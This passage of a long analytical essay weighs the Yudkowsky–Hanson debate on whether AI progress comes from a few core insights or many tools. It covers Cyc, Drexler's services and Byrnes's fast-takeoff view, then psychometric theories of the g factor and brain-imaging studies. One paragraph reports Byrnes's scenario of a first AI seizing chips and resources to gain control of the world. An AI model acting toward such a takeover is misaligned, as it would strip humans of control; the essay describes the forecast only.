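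Yudkowsky also thought it mattered that a single laboratory, DeepMind, had built the program. It was simpler than its predecessors, and the main obstacles to copying it were Google's chips and DeepMind's expertise. If Hanson was right, DeepMind should have needed specialised components from a market of other companies. In two years, computers went from never having come close to beating a professional to being so good that DeepMind hardly bothered with human opponents, and this happened without the program redesigning itself. Yudkowsky admitted that he would have lost money betting against such fast progress.

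Hanson replied that he had never denied that AI could improve quickly at one task. He was asking whether one system could overtake the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. He considered AlphaGo Zero one more addition to the many simple tools that already beat people at particular tasks. For example, a sorting program can put a million names in order faster than any clerk, and linear regression, a standard way to fit a line to data, makes better predictions than people in many fields.

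Hanson accepted that architecture can matter a lot inside a simple tool. But he argued that programmers solve most real problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and that their main difficulty is managing the complexity, not finding the right few tools. On the opposing view, once enough simple tools exist, a few obvious combinations will do nearly every job, so the team that finds the last tool might leap ahead. Hanson disagreed but conceded that neither view would be easy to prove wrong.

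Hanson has the stronger argument about breadth in this exchange. Go has fixed rules, a clear winner and unlimited practice, and few jobs have any of these. When DeepMind turned to StarCraft II, a more complicated computer game, its program began by imitating human players. The broadest systems since then, large language models, depend heavily on human writing.

But Hanson also proposed a test whose result is awkward for him. He thought the best evidence would be the complexity of the strongest and broadest systems, and at the time the main example was the human brain. Language models are now another example, and their basic design fits in a few pages of code. Hanson can fairly say that they learn a great many useful details in training. But no one had to supply those details one at a time, as his forecast of slow and widely shared progress seemed to require.

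### How the 2008 predictions turned out

Cyc, a hand-written database of everyday facts, is the clearest test of this debate. Before Cyc, Lenat built Eurisko, a program that could modify its own rules for making discoveries. Eurisko led him to conclude that AI systems learn slowly because they know so little. Hanson found this persuasive. In 2008 he admired Cyc's size and range, and expected serious AI projects to want to import its knowledge.

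Yudkowsky thought that Cyc hardly knew anything. He suggested replacing every English word in a system with a meaningless string of letters and seeing what it could still do. A chess computer would play exactly as before, because its ability to play doesn't depend on the word "bishop". Cyc would lose nearly everything except a little mathematics and logic. Elsewhere in the debate, he compared this kind of programmed knowledge to a tape recorder playing back human words.

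He was right about Cyc. Its owners say it holds about 25 million statements, and it still has customers, but language models can do far more without it. By 2011, Hanson had acknowledged that Cyc still didn't learn quickly, and suggested that Lenat might have collected too little content or the wrong content, or stored it in the wrong format.

The failure is stronger evidence against entering knowledge by hand than against the importance of knowledge. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so knowing a lot did turn out to matter. Hanson mistakenly thought that people would have to enter the knowledge piece by piece, which was a serious error in this context because it made progress look like a long list of separate jobs.

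Several other predictions from the debate are also possible to score, at least roughly.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will designed AI arrive before working copies of scanned human brains? | Yes | Probably not, by a small margin | Designed AI is far ahead |
| Will AI designs become more alike? | Differences would remain a barrier to sharing | Yes, as in most technologies | Most leading systems use closely related neural networks |
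| Will an improvement to one AI help others? | It would mostly stay where it was | Yes, increasingly | Better network designs have helped with text, speech and images alike |
| Can AIs share what they have learned? | Only with difficulty | Yes, as designs converge | Developers can sometimes merge versions of one model, but rarely models trained separately |
| How much computing power will AI need? | A 2008 desktop might be enough for a human-level mind | A great deal | Progress has used vastly more than a desktop |

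Hanson comes out slightly ahead of Yudkowsky, though anyone who gives Cyc a lot of weight could call it a draw. Hanson did best where he relied on ordinary economics, such as the tendency of new technologies to settle on a standard design. The row on computing power needs a caveat, because Yudkowsky's claim was about what the best possible design could do, and he can say that everyone is using an inefficient one. That is hard to refute, but someone who believed him in 2008 would have been surprised by the data centres built since then.

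Yudkowsky has also claimed GPT-3 as a success for his view, arguing that Hanson did not expect one fairly simple system to do so many things. That is a reasonable point about Hanson, but it gives Yudkowsky somewhat too much credit. During the debate, he predicted that a human-level AI would have broad abilities, but he didn't clearly predict that a simple network would develop them long before it reached human level.

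*We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), another essay on Astral Codex Ten, describes how odd this breadth looked to experts, many of whom thought progress would need linguists to work on language and neuroscientists to work on vision. To them, relying on general intelligence was like trying to build a car by adding horsepower, without working on pistons or spark plugs. OpenAI tried the general approach anyway, and it worked. Years earlier, the speech-recognition pioneer Frederick Jelinek had joked that his system got better every time he fired a linguist.

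General methods with more computing power and data keep outperforming attempts to build human understanding into AI. The computer scientist Richard Sutton calls this the bitter lesson. It supports Yudkowsky's view that one method can cover many subjects. But it also supports Hanson on hardware, because he had said that old methods succeed when people can afford to run them on a larger scale.

### Drexler's services

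*How Lumpy AI Services?* quotes Drexler's 2019 report on AI services at length. Drexler's most important distinction is between being good at a task and learning to be good at it. For example, one service translates documents, another trains better translation services, a third tests them, and others work out what the customer wants. None of these services needs broad goals of its own.

Drexler thinks that this would be safer, because a program that only translates contracts has little reason to take over the world. Self-improvement would come from services upgrading other services, so the system as a whole could advance very fast without any single agent that rewrites itself. The idea follows ordinary software practice, in which programmers split a large program into parts and control how the parts communicate. In 1988, Drexler and the computer scientist Mark Miller described computing as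 a kind of market in which small modules own resources and trade with one another.

The blogger Peter McCluskey was only mildly persuaded. He considered the task of curing cancer. Drexler would have people break it into narrow goals, with a lot of help from AI, and check that each was compatible with human welfare. McCluskey thought the checking might delay a cure by hours or months, compared with handing the whole problem to a single agent. He found the example not quite decisive, but it unsettled him because people with cancer would want the faster system.

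Another critic argued that the more powerful each service is, the harder it is to make sure it's safe. But the critic also argued that weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent, especially if humans have to understand what every part does.

Shah based his objection on the recent history of AI. Engineers used to build many systems as a chain of separate stages. A speech recogniser, for example, might have one part that identified sounds, another that matched them to words, and another that estimated which sentences were likely. If the first part misidentified a sound, the later ones had little chance of correcting the error. An *end-to-end* speech recogniser is one network that learns to turn a recording directly into text, so training can adjust everything to improve the final result. Shah thought that the end-to-end approach works better whenever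 it's possible. He accepted that structured systems tend to arrive sooner and need less computing power, so he expected Drexler's services to come first.

Hanson was unimpressed by this reasoning because people have made the same mistake about companies. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to merge each industry into a monopoly and then merge the monopolies, but most scholars now think even unregulated firms wouldn't grow that large, since it rarely pays to make everything in-house. He thought beginners also tend to underestimate how hard it is to build large software systems without much internal structure. Even the best machine-learning systems of 2019 had plenty of structure, and he expected broader ones to need much more.

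The comparison with firms has a weakness, though. Large companies become clumsy partly because managers can't see or control what their employees think. Developers, by contrast, adjust all of a neural network's connections to improve the same score, so one of the main reasons for splitting up a large firm may not apply inside a network.

Evidence since 2019 partly supports Shah's view. Translation was one of Drexler's examples of a service, and it is now one of many things a general chatbot can do. But chatbots also use search engines and other outside programs, so a good deal of Drexler's picture still holds.

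### Byrnes's undiscovered core

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, has made the most ambitious recent case that intelligence is a few large systems. According to Shapira in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Byrnes has a physics doctorate, has spent five years studying how brains work, and puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 90 per cent.

Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has found and language models don't have. His main evidence is the human brain, which learns an enormous range of subjects with one basic design. He thinks developers are making up for the missing core with huge amounts of computing power and labour.

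Byrnes explains the difference with the example of getting an AI to do an industrial design job. Many economists expect people to do a lot of work to adapt the AI to the task, while many AI researchers expect other AIs to eventually do that work. Byrnes thinks nobody will have to do it. A person who wants to learn industrial design doesn't need a new type of brain, and he expects a copy of the right kind of AI to work it out the same way.

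He guesses that an AI as capable and fast as a person could run on something like one gaming graphics chip, and could even learn everything from scratch on that chip. The learning would take a thousandth of the computing that developers used to train language models in 2022. Once the new approach does anything impressive, he expects it to need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to become superintelligent. *AI-2027*, a well-known forecast that assumes continued progress with language models, estimates that the same step would take millions of person-years.

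The obvious objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable idea. Byrnes concedes that big, profitable breakthroughs that could have happened much earlier are rare. But people took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases. Mathematicians still haven't proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize, and a problem can be very hard to solve even if its solution is short.

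Another objection, from Christiano, is that the advantages of machines should arrive gradually. Developers can already copy an AI, speed it up or make it larger, so they could use these methods to make up for its other weaknesses well before it thinks like a person. Byrnes answers that progress would be smooth only if there were a bottleneck that was slow to fix and kept the AI below superintelligence, but still let it do impressive work. He can't think of one.

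Hanson's mass of detail would fit quite well. Byrnes replies that once people understand the brain in outline, he expects them to find its remaining tricks in the 100,000 or so papers neuroscientists have already written. This seems optimistic, because by his own account there are dozens of theories about what the layers of the cortex (the brain's folded outer sheet) do, and they all disagree.

He also disagrees with Yudkowsky about self-improvement. He agrees that an AI could speed up its own development, but he doesn't think a sudden takeoff depends on it. In his view, an AI that was brilliant at AI research would already have the general ability that matters, and would be brilliant at everything else. He estimates that AI would take at most two years to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent, and he doesn't rule out zero if a single training run covers the whole range.

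All of this depends on Byrnes's belief that language models will never reach superintelligence, even with further training and better software around them. He says that he won't argue for this belief in the essay, and that people will probably find out soon whether it is true. In a note added in July 2026, he calls it somewhat misleading to say that language models improve through a long series of better algorithms. He thinks whatever truth there is in that claim comes from these models' dependence on data and computing power, which brain-like AI wouldn't share.

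His scenario doesn't need much secrecy. He expects the crucial ideas to come from researchers who experiment with small models and publish their work. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then afford to use the method. He still expects the first AI to be able to crush all its competitors by seizing computer chips and other resources before they are ready. But he estimates that training an AI to adult human level would take only a couple of weeks. A rival who read the same paper and started on the same day might finish at almost the same time, so the winner would need to turn a lead of days, or even hours, into control of the world.

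## Does the g factor show that human intelligence is one thing?

At the Jane Street debate, Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists have argued about much the same question for over a century, with far more data and some useful mathematics.

### The positive manifold

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman studied children's school marks and found that those who did well in one subject usually did well in the others. According to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*, researchers have since found the same pattern in many cultures and populations. Psychologists call this pattern, in which scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, the *positive manifold*.

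A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores go together. At 0, knowing a person's score on one test doesn't help predict their score on the other, and at 1 it predicts the other perfectly. Suppose vocabulary and mental rotation (picturing an object from a different angle) correlate at 0.4. If someone beats 84 per cent of people at vocabulary, the best guess is that they beat about 66 per cent at mental rotation. So many people with large vocabularies will still be bad at mental rotation.

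Researchers could have found the opposite pattern. Time spent reading can't be spent on geometry, so people who were very good at one thing might have been worse than average at the rest.

### How to extract a factor

Spearman proposed that every test measures two things: a general ability, which he called *g*, and something specific to that test. If all scores are on the same scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then a person's scores on two tests are:

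*z*₁ = *a*₁*g* + *s*₁

*z*₂ = *a*₂*g* + *s*₂

The numbers *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the tests' *loadings*, which measure how closely each test follows *g*. The specific parts, *s*₁ and *s*₂, are unrelated to *g* and to each other. The two tests therefore have nothing in common except *g*, and their correlation is the product of their loadings:

*r*₁₂ = *a*₁*a*₂

Two tests with loadings of 0.7 and 0.6 correlate at 0.42. A third test with a loading of 0.5 correlates with the first at 0.35 and with the second at 0.30.

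Nobody can observe *g* directly, but a psychologist who has the three correlations can work backwards to the loadings. For the first test:

*a*₁² = *r*₁₂*r*₁₃/*r*₂₃ = (0.42 × 0.35)/0.30 = 0.49

So *a*₁ is 0.7. With more tests, the psychologist can calculate the same loading from several different trios, and if Spearman's model is right, the answers will roughly agree. In practice, a computer finds the loadings that come closest to reproducing the whole table of correlations, a method called factor analysis.

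A related method, principal component analysis, looks for the weighted total of the scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. If *K* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the first component explains this share of the variance:

(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K*

The formula follows from the variance, or spread, of the scores. Each test has a variance of 1 on the common scale, so the total variance of the *K* tests is *K*. Since all the tests correlate equally, the best weights are equal. The plain sum of the scores has a variance of *K* + *K*(*K* − 1)*r*. Giving each test a weight of 1/√*K*, so that the squared weights add up to 1, divides this by *K* and leaves 1 + (*K* − 1)*r*. Dividing that by the total variance, *K*, gives the share.

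For ten tests that all correlate at 0.4, the first component explains 46 per cent of the variance. For five such tests it explains 52 per cent, and for fifty, 41 per cent. Even with ten unrelated tests it would explain 10 per cent, because the first component always explains at least as much variance as a single test contributes. These percentages are therefore comparable only between sets of tests of about the same size.

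In Spearman's model, each of the ten tests would have a loading of about 0.63, and *g* would explain 40 per cent of the variance. The first principal component explains slightly more because it also includes some of the variance specific to each test.

In people, *g* typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in intelligence tests, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. That is a large share for one factor, but roughly half of the variance comes from everything else.

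### One g from three sets of tests

Spearman's original model was too simple. Two spatial tests usually correlate more closely than their loadings on *g* can explain, so they must share something else. In 1993 the psychologist John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 datasets and arrived at a hierarchy with three levels. Narrow abilities, such as memory span, are at the bottom. Broad abilities, including fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised knowledge (what a person has learned), are in the middle. The broad abilities also correlate with one another, so *g* is at the top.

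In *Just one g*, Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) tested whether *g* depends on which tests psychologists choose. Over six days, they gave 436 adults, most of them twins who had grown up apart, 42 tests from three batteries. Different psychologists had designed the batteries, with different ideas about what intelligence is. One emphasised verbal knowledge and inductive reasoning, another patterns and non-verbal reasoning, and the third was a standard IQ test. The researchers extracted a separate *g* from each battery, and the three factors correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. *Still just 1 g* (2008) replicated the finding with five batteries.

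So *g* is not just a product of one particular test battery. But Johnson and colleagues also warned against treating the remaining variation as noise. People differed in abilities such as memory span and numerical facility in ways that *g* didn't capture, and these differences were consistent across batteries.

The individual loadings are a bit surprising:

| Test | Loading on *g* |
|---|---|
| Working out relationships in a family tree | 0.85 |
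| Vocabulary (three versions) | 0.81 to 0.82 |
| Raven's matrices | 0.67 |
| Mental rotation | 0.48 |
| Tracing a path through a grid of dots | 0.31 |

All three vocabulary tests had higher loadings on *g* here than Raven's matrices, in which people choose the shape that completes a pattern. Psychologists have commonly believed that the Raven measures *g* better than any other test, though the researchers gave it in a modified form. The correlation that *g* alone would produce between two tests is the product of their loadings, which is about 0.55 for vocabulary and the Raven but only 0.25 for vocabulary and tracing paths through dots.

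The batteries had a noticeable gap. The researchers left out a test of aesthetic judgement because they didn't consider it directly relevant to cognitive ability, and they skipped tests of hearing, drawing and originality to save time. None of the tests involved singing, dancing or comforting a crying child. A critic could say that all three batteries agreed because they all measured the kind of thing that psychologists put in intelligence tests.

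### Gardner's eight intelligences

The psychologist Howard Gardner has been the best-known critic of this kind since his book *Frames of Mind* came out in 1983. He thinks that people have several relatively independent intelligences, and that ordinary IQ tests measure only the first two in this list:

- linguistic
- logical-mathematical
- spatial
- musical
- bodily-kinesthetic, which means using one's own body skilfully
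- interpersonal, which means understanding other people
- intrapersonal, which means understanding oneself
- naturalistic, which means telling apart plants, animals, rocks and so on

Gardner added naturalistic intelligence to his list in the mid-1990s. Other people have proposed moral, humorous and cooking intelligences, and Gardner has considered an "existential" one for questions about life and death, but he doesn't think any of these meets his criteria well enough.

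Davis, Christodoulou and Seider (2011), in *The Theory of Multiple Intelligences*, a chapter that they wrote with Gardner, list eight criteria. A candidate intelligence should:

- stand apart from other abilities in some unusual people, such as prodigies, savants or stroke patients
- have its own basis in the brain
- develop along its own path as a child grows up
- have some basis in evolution
- lend itself to a system of symbols, like writing or musical notation
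- have support from psychological tests
- be separable from the other intelligences in experiments
- have its own core set of mental operations

Only one of Gardner's eight criteria concerns tests like Spearman's. Gardner built his theory from hundreds of studies in fields such as neuroscience, anthropology and psychology. He had also spent a decade studying patients with brain damage, who often lost some abilities and kept others. As evidence for interpersonal intelligence, Davis and colleagues point to research on how children learn to understand other minds, and to disorders in which people lose their social judgement. Gardner still relies on evidence of this kind. In *The Dissociation between Linguistic Intelligence and Logical-Mathematical Intelligence*, Gardner (2026) welcomed research on patients with severe aphasia (loss of language) who can still solve logical puzzles.

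The philosopher John White has objected that choosing and applying the criteria is subjective, so a psychologist with a different background would have ended up with a different list. Davis and colleagues accept that Gardner's training influenced the criteria but deny that this makes them flawed.

Gardner and Moran (2006), in *The Science of Multiple Intelligences Theory*, place Gardner's theory between a single all-purpose intelligence and an "innumerable collection" of small modules. This is very different from Hanson's mass of separate tools, though each of Gardner's intelligences is made of finer parts. Linguistic intelligence, for example, includes sensitivity to grammar, to metaphor and to the structure of stories.

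### Testing Gardner's theory

If the intelligences are independent, tests of them shouldn't all correlate. In *Beyond g*, Visser gave 200 people two tests for each of the eight intelligences and a separate test of general ability. (Her thesis has the same title as a 2006 article she wrote with Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon.) She included non-verbal tests for most of the intelligences so that people with good language skills wouldn't automatically do well at everything.

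The positive manifold appeared again, along with a large general factor. Every test of a purely cognitive ability correlated significantly with general ability. The two tests with the highest loadings on the general factor were a test of mathematical reasoning and a classification test meant to measure naturalistic intelligence. This counts against Gardner's conclusion that naturalistic intelligence is separate enough to deserve its own place on his list.

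But the musical tests, the bodily-kinesthetic tests and one of the intrapersonal tests did not correlate significantly with general ability. In a group of 200, any correlation above about 0.14 normally counts as significant, so these correlations must have been weak. Either the abilities are fairly separate from *g* or the tests didn't measure them well. In the first case, Gardner was right about music and movement but wrong about most of the rest.

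Gardner accepts that the positive manifold exists. He writes that almost every test of ability correlates at least a little with the others, in a passage quoted in *Are there multiple intelligences in the human mind* by RIOT IQ, which sells intelligence tests. He objects mainly to the tests. Gardner and Moran want "intelligence-fair" tests, which would, for example, measure social skill by watching people interact instead of giving them a questionnaire. In *Addressing Critics of MI Theory*, Gardner says he can't take seriously the idea that only a short written or computerised test can measure intellect.

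This complaint is partly right. A written test of social skill also measures reading, which could produce correlations between abilities that are separate in real life. But Visser's non-verbal tests should have reduced that problem, and the general factor still appeared.

Gardner and Moran also suggest that correlations between tests might reflect the way the intelligences interact. They distinguish "laser" profiles, in which one or two intelligences are far stronger than the others, from "searchlight" profiles, in which several are about equally strong and a person moves easily between them. This doesn't help much, because saying that many people have level profiles, some higher than others, just restates the positive manifold, in which people who are good at one thing tend to be good at the rest.

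Finally, Gardner and his colleagues say that no single test could refute the theory because, like the theories of evolution and plate tectonics, it brings together evidence from many fields. That's true of many good theories, but Gardner calls the intelligences "relatively independent" without saying whether a typical correlation between them of 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 would be too high. Without a figure, it's hard to say what result would count against the theory.

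### A summary or a cause

Visser's results make it hard to deny that there is a general factor, but even if Gardner is wrong about that, Spearman could still be wrong that the factor reflects a single underlying thing. A factor summarises a table of correlations and needn't correspond to anything in the brain. Similarly, a consumer price index summarises thousands of prices and rises when most of them do, but it doesn't cause them to rise.

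Krakauer (2026) gives the two ideas separate names in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a paper mostly about AI models' test scores. *Psychometric g* is the statistical pattern, which hardly anyone disputes. *Psychological g* is a real capacity in the mind that causes the pattern. Spearman thought this capacity might be a kind of mental energy, and the psychologist Arthur Jensen later suggested processing speed or the efficiency of the brain's cells.

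*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* makes a serious criticism of the causal version. After a century of research, psychologists still don't agree on where *g* comes from, how it works in the brain or how it develops. The theory describes well how people differ, but it doesn't help explain how the mind works. Three other theories explain the same correlations without any psychological *g*.

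### Thomson's thousand elements

The oldest of them dates from 1916, when the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a mind with no general ability could produce Spearman's pattern.

Suppose a mind contains 1,000 elements, and having a good version of one doesn't change a person's chance of having a good version of any other. Each test draws on a random set of these elements, and a person's score is their total quality. If test A uses 490 elements and test B uses 360, they will share about 176 on average (49 per cent of 360). These shared elements are the only reason the two scores correlate.

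To get the correlation, divide the number of shared elements by the square root of the product of the two totals:

176.4/√(490 × 360) = 176.4/420 = 0.42

More generally, if there are *N* elements and the tests use fractions *p* and *q* of them, they share about *pqN*. Each element has the same variance, so this is also the covariance of the two scores, and the scores have variances of *pN* and *qN*. The correlation is therefore:

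*pqN*/√(*pN* × *qN*) = √(*pq*)

Spearman's model gives the same answer, 0.42, if the tests have loadings of 0.7 and 0.6, which are the square roots of 0.49 and 0.36. The two models also agree for every other pair of tests. A psychologist who gave Thomson's tests to a large group of people would find one clear general factor and could easily conclude that these people had a single general ability, when in fact they had 1,000 unrelated ones. In Thomson's model, *g* is just a rough measure of how good a person's elements are overall.

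Thomson's model can also explain the near-perfect correlations that Johnson and colleagues found. If two batteries both draw at random on the same elements, tests from different batteries correlate by the same formula as tests within one battery. Factor analysis would then yield identical general factors. So the result is good evidence that *g* is stable, but it can't show whether *g* is one ability or the combined effect of many.

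*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* summarises several objections to Thomson's theory from Jensen and another psychologist, Hans Eysenck. Some very narrow tests have high loadings, although a narrow test presumably uses few elements. Some tests that look unrelated correlate strongly, while scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards often correlate only modestly. And brain damage sometimes affects a very specific ability, which is odd if every ability uses elements from all over the mind.

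The loadings from the three batteries show how serious the first objection is. A vocabulary test with a loading of 0.82 would have to use about 67 per cent of the mind's elements, which seems far too many for choosing a synonym from a list. One possible answer is that people need many more elements to learn the words over twenty years than to recall them in the test. Tracing a path through a grid of dots requires no particular prior learning, and that test would use only about 10 per cent.

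The other objections mostly count against the idea that tests draw on elements *at random*. Minds are probably more organised than that, but an organised mind can still have many parts.

### Abilities that help one another grow

In 2006 the psychologist Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed a different explanation, called *mutualism*. They suggested that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because they help one another develop. For example, a child with a good vocabulary can follow more complicated arguments, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean.

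They based their equation on the ones that biologists use for species that benefit from living together. If *x*ᵢ is the current level of ability *i*, its rate of growth is:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*L*ᵢ) + *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(Σ*M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ)/*L*ᵢ

Here *c*ᵢ sets how fast the ability grows, *L*ᵢ is the level it would reach with no help from the others, and *M*ᵢⱼ is how much ability *j* helps it. The sum covers all the other abilities. The first half of the equation describes ordinary growth, which slows down as the ability approaches its limit, and the second half adds the help. Growth stops when:

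*x*ᵢ = *L*ᵢ + Σ*M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ

Suppose vocabulary and reasoning help each other with a strength of 0.2. Anna has a limit of 100 for each, and the help raises her to 125 in both. Beth also has a limit of 100 for vocabulary, but her limit for reasoning is 120. She ends up with about 146 in reasoning and 129 in vocabulary. Her vocabulary is about 4 points higher than Anna's because her stronger reasoning has helped her more in learning words.

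This would produce a correlation of about 0.38 between vocabulary and reasoning across a large population in which the two limits vary equally and independently. With more abilities, much weaker links can produce a similar correlation. If ten abilities all help one another with a strength of only 0.07, every pair will correlate at about 0.42. A general factor would appear in adults' test scores even though nobody was born with a general ability.

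Some evidence supports this. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* followed 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. People who started with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. The researchers compared mutualism with a model in which *g* drives both abilities, and with one in which people use their reasoning ability to learn facts and words. Mutualism best accounted for the changes.

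This is better evidence than correlations measured on a single day, because it shows which ability came first. But the study covers only two abilities, and the researchers didn't change either one. Something else, such as a good school, might have improved whichever ability was lagging.

### The same bottleneck in many tests

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed *process overlap theory* in 2016. Like Thomson, they think each test uses many separate mental processes, but they don't think it draws on them at random. Some are *executive* processes, which control attention, ignore distractions and keep track of goals, and nearly all tests use some of these. Others are specific to one area, such as language or space, and only tests in that area use them. This explains Carroll's hierarchy neatly. Two spatial tests share spatial processes as well as executive ones, so they correlate more closely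 with each other than with a vocabulary test.

Executive processes also act as a bottleneck, so strength in one area can't make up for weakness in them. Suppose that solving a spatial puzzle requires both keeping track of the goal and rotating a shape correctly. Someone who manages the first 90 per cent of the time and the second 80 per cent of the time will solve about 72 per cent of such puzzles. Someone who rotates shapes equally well but keeps track of the goal only half the time will solve 40 per cent. Even if they rotated every shape correctly, they couldn't solve more than half of the puzzles, and the same weakness would hold them back in arithmetic and reading.

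A 2023 experiment gives the theory some support. In *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, people did worse on a hard version of Raven's matrices when the researchers also put a load on their central executive, the part of working memory that directs attention. A load on their short-term memory for sounds or images had no such effect. So the puzzles seem to depend more on executive processes than on how much a person can store.

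But a process can be essential to a task without explaining why some people are better at it than others. Everyone needs oxygen to solve Raven's matrices, but it explains very little of why most people's scores differ. In the 2023 paper, tests of how well people combine several pieces of information predicted fluid intelligence much better than tests of executive control did.

Frischkorn and von Bastian (2021), in *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, reanalysed differences between people on tasks that measure three executive processes: holding back a response, switching between tasks and clearing old information out of working memory. The general factors that showed a moderate relationship reflected how quickly people processed information overall. This is awkward for process-overlap theory because overall speed seems closer to Jensen's *g*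 than to a set of separate executive processes.

### What an experiment would have to show

The most direct way to distinguish between these theories would be to train one ability and see whether others improve. If a single general ability causes the correlations, learning thousands of new words should improve a person's vocabulary score without making them better at reasoning. In Thomson's model, training for one test would help with others only to the extent that it improved elements they shared. Under process overlap theory, training an executive process should help with nearly everything, while training a spatial one should help only with spatial tasks. If mutualism is right, a gain in any ability should slowly spread to the ones it helps.

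In experiments, people who do memory training or play brain-training games get better at the tasks they practise and at very similar ones, but there's little good evidence that they get better at thinking in general.

The ten-ability example shows why this may not count against mutualism. With links of 0.07, training that raised the limit on one ability by 10 points would eventually raise that ability by about 11 points and each of the others by less than 2. A typical experiment lasts a few weeks, tests a modest number of people and might not raise anyone's limit. It would probably miss an effect that small, especially if the effect took years to build up.

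The results are also weak evidence for Spearman's theory. If the games taught people a few tricks for specific puzzles, none of the theories would predict a general improvement. A useful experiment would have to produce a large and lasting gain in one ability, then follow people for years while their schooling stayed otherwise the same. It would be expensive, and few parents would probably volunteer their children.

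### How many parts does g imply?

The theories agree on the correlations but differ greatly on what would happen if someone improved a single part of the mind.

| Theory | Parts | What *g* is | Effect of improving one part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman | One general ability and many specific ones | A cause | Improving the general ability helps with every task |
| Thomson | Many independent elements | The overall quality of a person's elements | A tiny gain in every task that uses the element |
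| Mutualism | Several abilities that help one another grow | A summary of how far they have all developed | A large gain in one ability, and small, slow gains in the others |
| Process overlap | Many processes, some of which nearly every task needs | A summary of the shared processes | A broad gain from an executive process, and a narrow one from the rest |

The positive manifold rules out one simple picture, in which every test uses its own module and nothing connects the modules or their development, because the correlations would then be close to zero. But tests can correlate without relying on a shared part. Rich carpenters tend to own good saws and good hammers, so saw quality and hammer quality will correlate across toolboxes, even though a better saw does nothing for the hammer. Good nutrition, good schools and genes that affect the whole brain could likewise make the quality of separate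 mental modules correlate. Hanson made roughly this point when he suggested brain chemistry as an explanation.

A mechanism that worked equally well in everyone would also contribute nothing to *g*, even if all human thought depended on it, because factor analysis uses only differences between people. Yudkowsky's few shared algorithms might be nearly identical in everyone, so he could be right about them even if Thomson was right about *g*.

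## What do brains, genes and the comparison with apes show?

Brain scans and brain injuries can sometimes reveal a mechanism that test scores can't detect because it works equally well in everyone. Scans show which parts of the brain people use for a task, and injuries show which parts they need for it.

### Two networks in a scanner

Hanson relies particularly on one brain study, *Fractionating Human Intelligence* (2012), by the neuroscientist Adam Hampshire and three colleagues. In the passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, Hanson cites it as evidence that many distinct modules contribute to each task. The researchers used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow as an indirect sign of brain activity, to scan 16 people doing 12 short mental tests. They gave the same tests online to more than 44,000 others.

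The researchers focused on areas of the frontal and parietal lobes that become active in many difficult tasks, and found two networks there. One was most active when people had to hold information in mind, and the other when they had to reason. The online scores divided in a similar way, with a third factor for verbal tests. A university press release said the research had debunked "the IQ myth".

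Hampshire and his co-author Adrian Owen later published an analysis of the whole brain, which also produced three components. These are the loadings of four of the tests:

| Test | Short-term memory | Reasoning | Verbal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering a sequence of locations | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Repeating digits | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| Rotating shapes | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Deductive reasoning | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.12 |

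All 12 tests drew on all three components to some extent, so scores would correlate even if the components were unrelated, as they do in Thomson's model of a thousand elements.

It's an odd study for Hanson to cite, because three components is not many. A mind with three big systems, all used for nearly everything, could fit Yudkowsky's view. In Hanson's defence, 12 tests can't reveal more than 12 components, however many the brain has. Hampshire and Owen expect that a wider range of tests would separate more networks.

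### The argument over the two networks

*Neuron*, which published the study, had invited the psychologist Richard Haier to write a short introduction to it. He and four colleagues sent a sceptical one, then a list of 20 criticisms, and the journal decided not to run the introduction. Haier and his colleagues published the introduction and the criticisms in *A comment on “Fractionating Intelligence” and the peer review process* (Haier, Karama and colleagues, 2014).

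Their main criticism concerns a step in factor analysis called *rotation*. Suppose someone scores 110 for memory and 90 for reasoning. The same person can be described as averaging 100 and scoring 20 points higher for memory than for reasoning. Both descriptions contain the same information, so arithmetic can't show which one matches the brain. Rotation means switching from one such description to another, and Hampshire's team chose a kind that forces the factors to be uncorrelated. Before this step, the brain data had a general factor about as strong as the one in ordinary test scores. Haier and colleagues wanted a method that allows the factors to correlate, so that the data could show how independent they were.

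They also objected that the researchers had averaged the scans of all 16 people, which removed individual differences, and then used the averages to explain differences among the people online. They compared this to using average test scores from Massachusetts counties to understand how individuals in China differ.

Hampshire and Owen (2014), in *RE: Comment about ‘Fractionating Human Intelligence’*, answered the first point with a calculation that needs no rotation. They measured how active six brain regions were in each test, compared with rest. Across the tests, activity in regions of the same network correlated at between 0.59 and 0.98, while none of the correlations between the two networks was significant. They also found that the unrotated general factor from the main brain analysis correlated at only 0.17 with the one from the online scores. The 0.17 is weak evidence, because with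 just 12 tests a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant.

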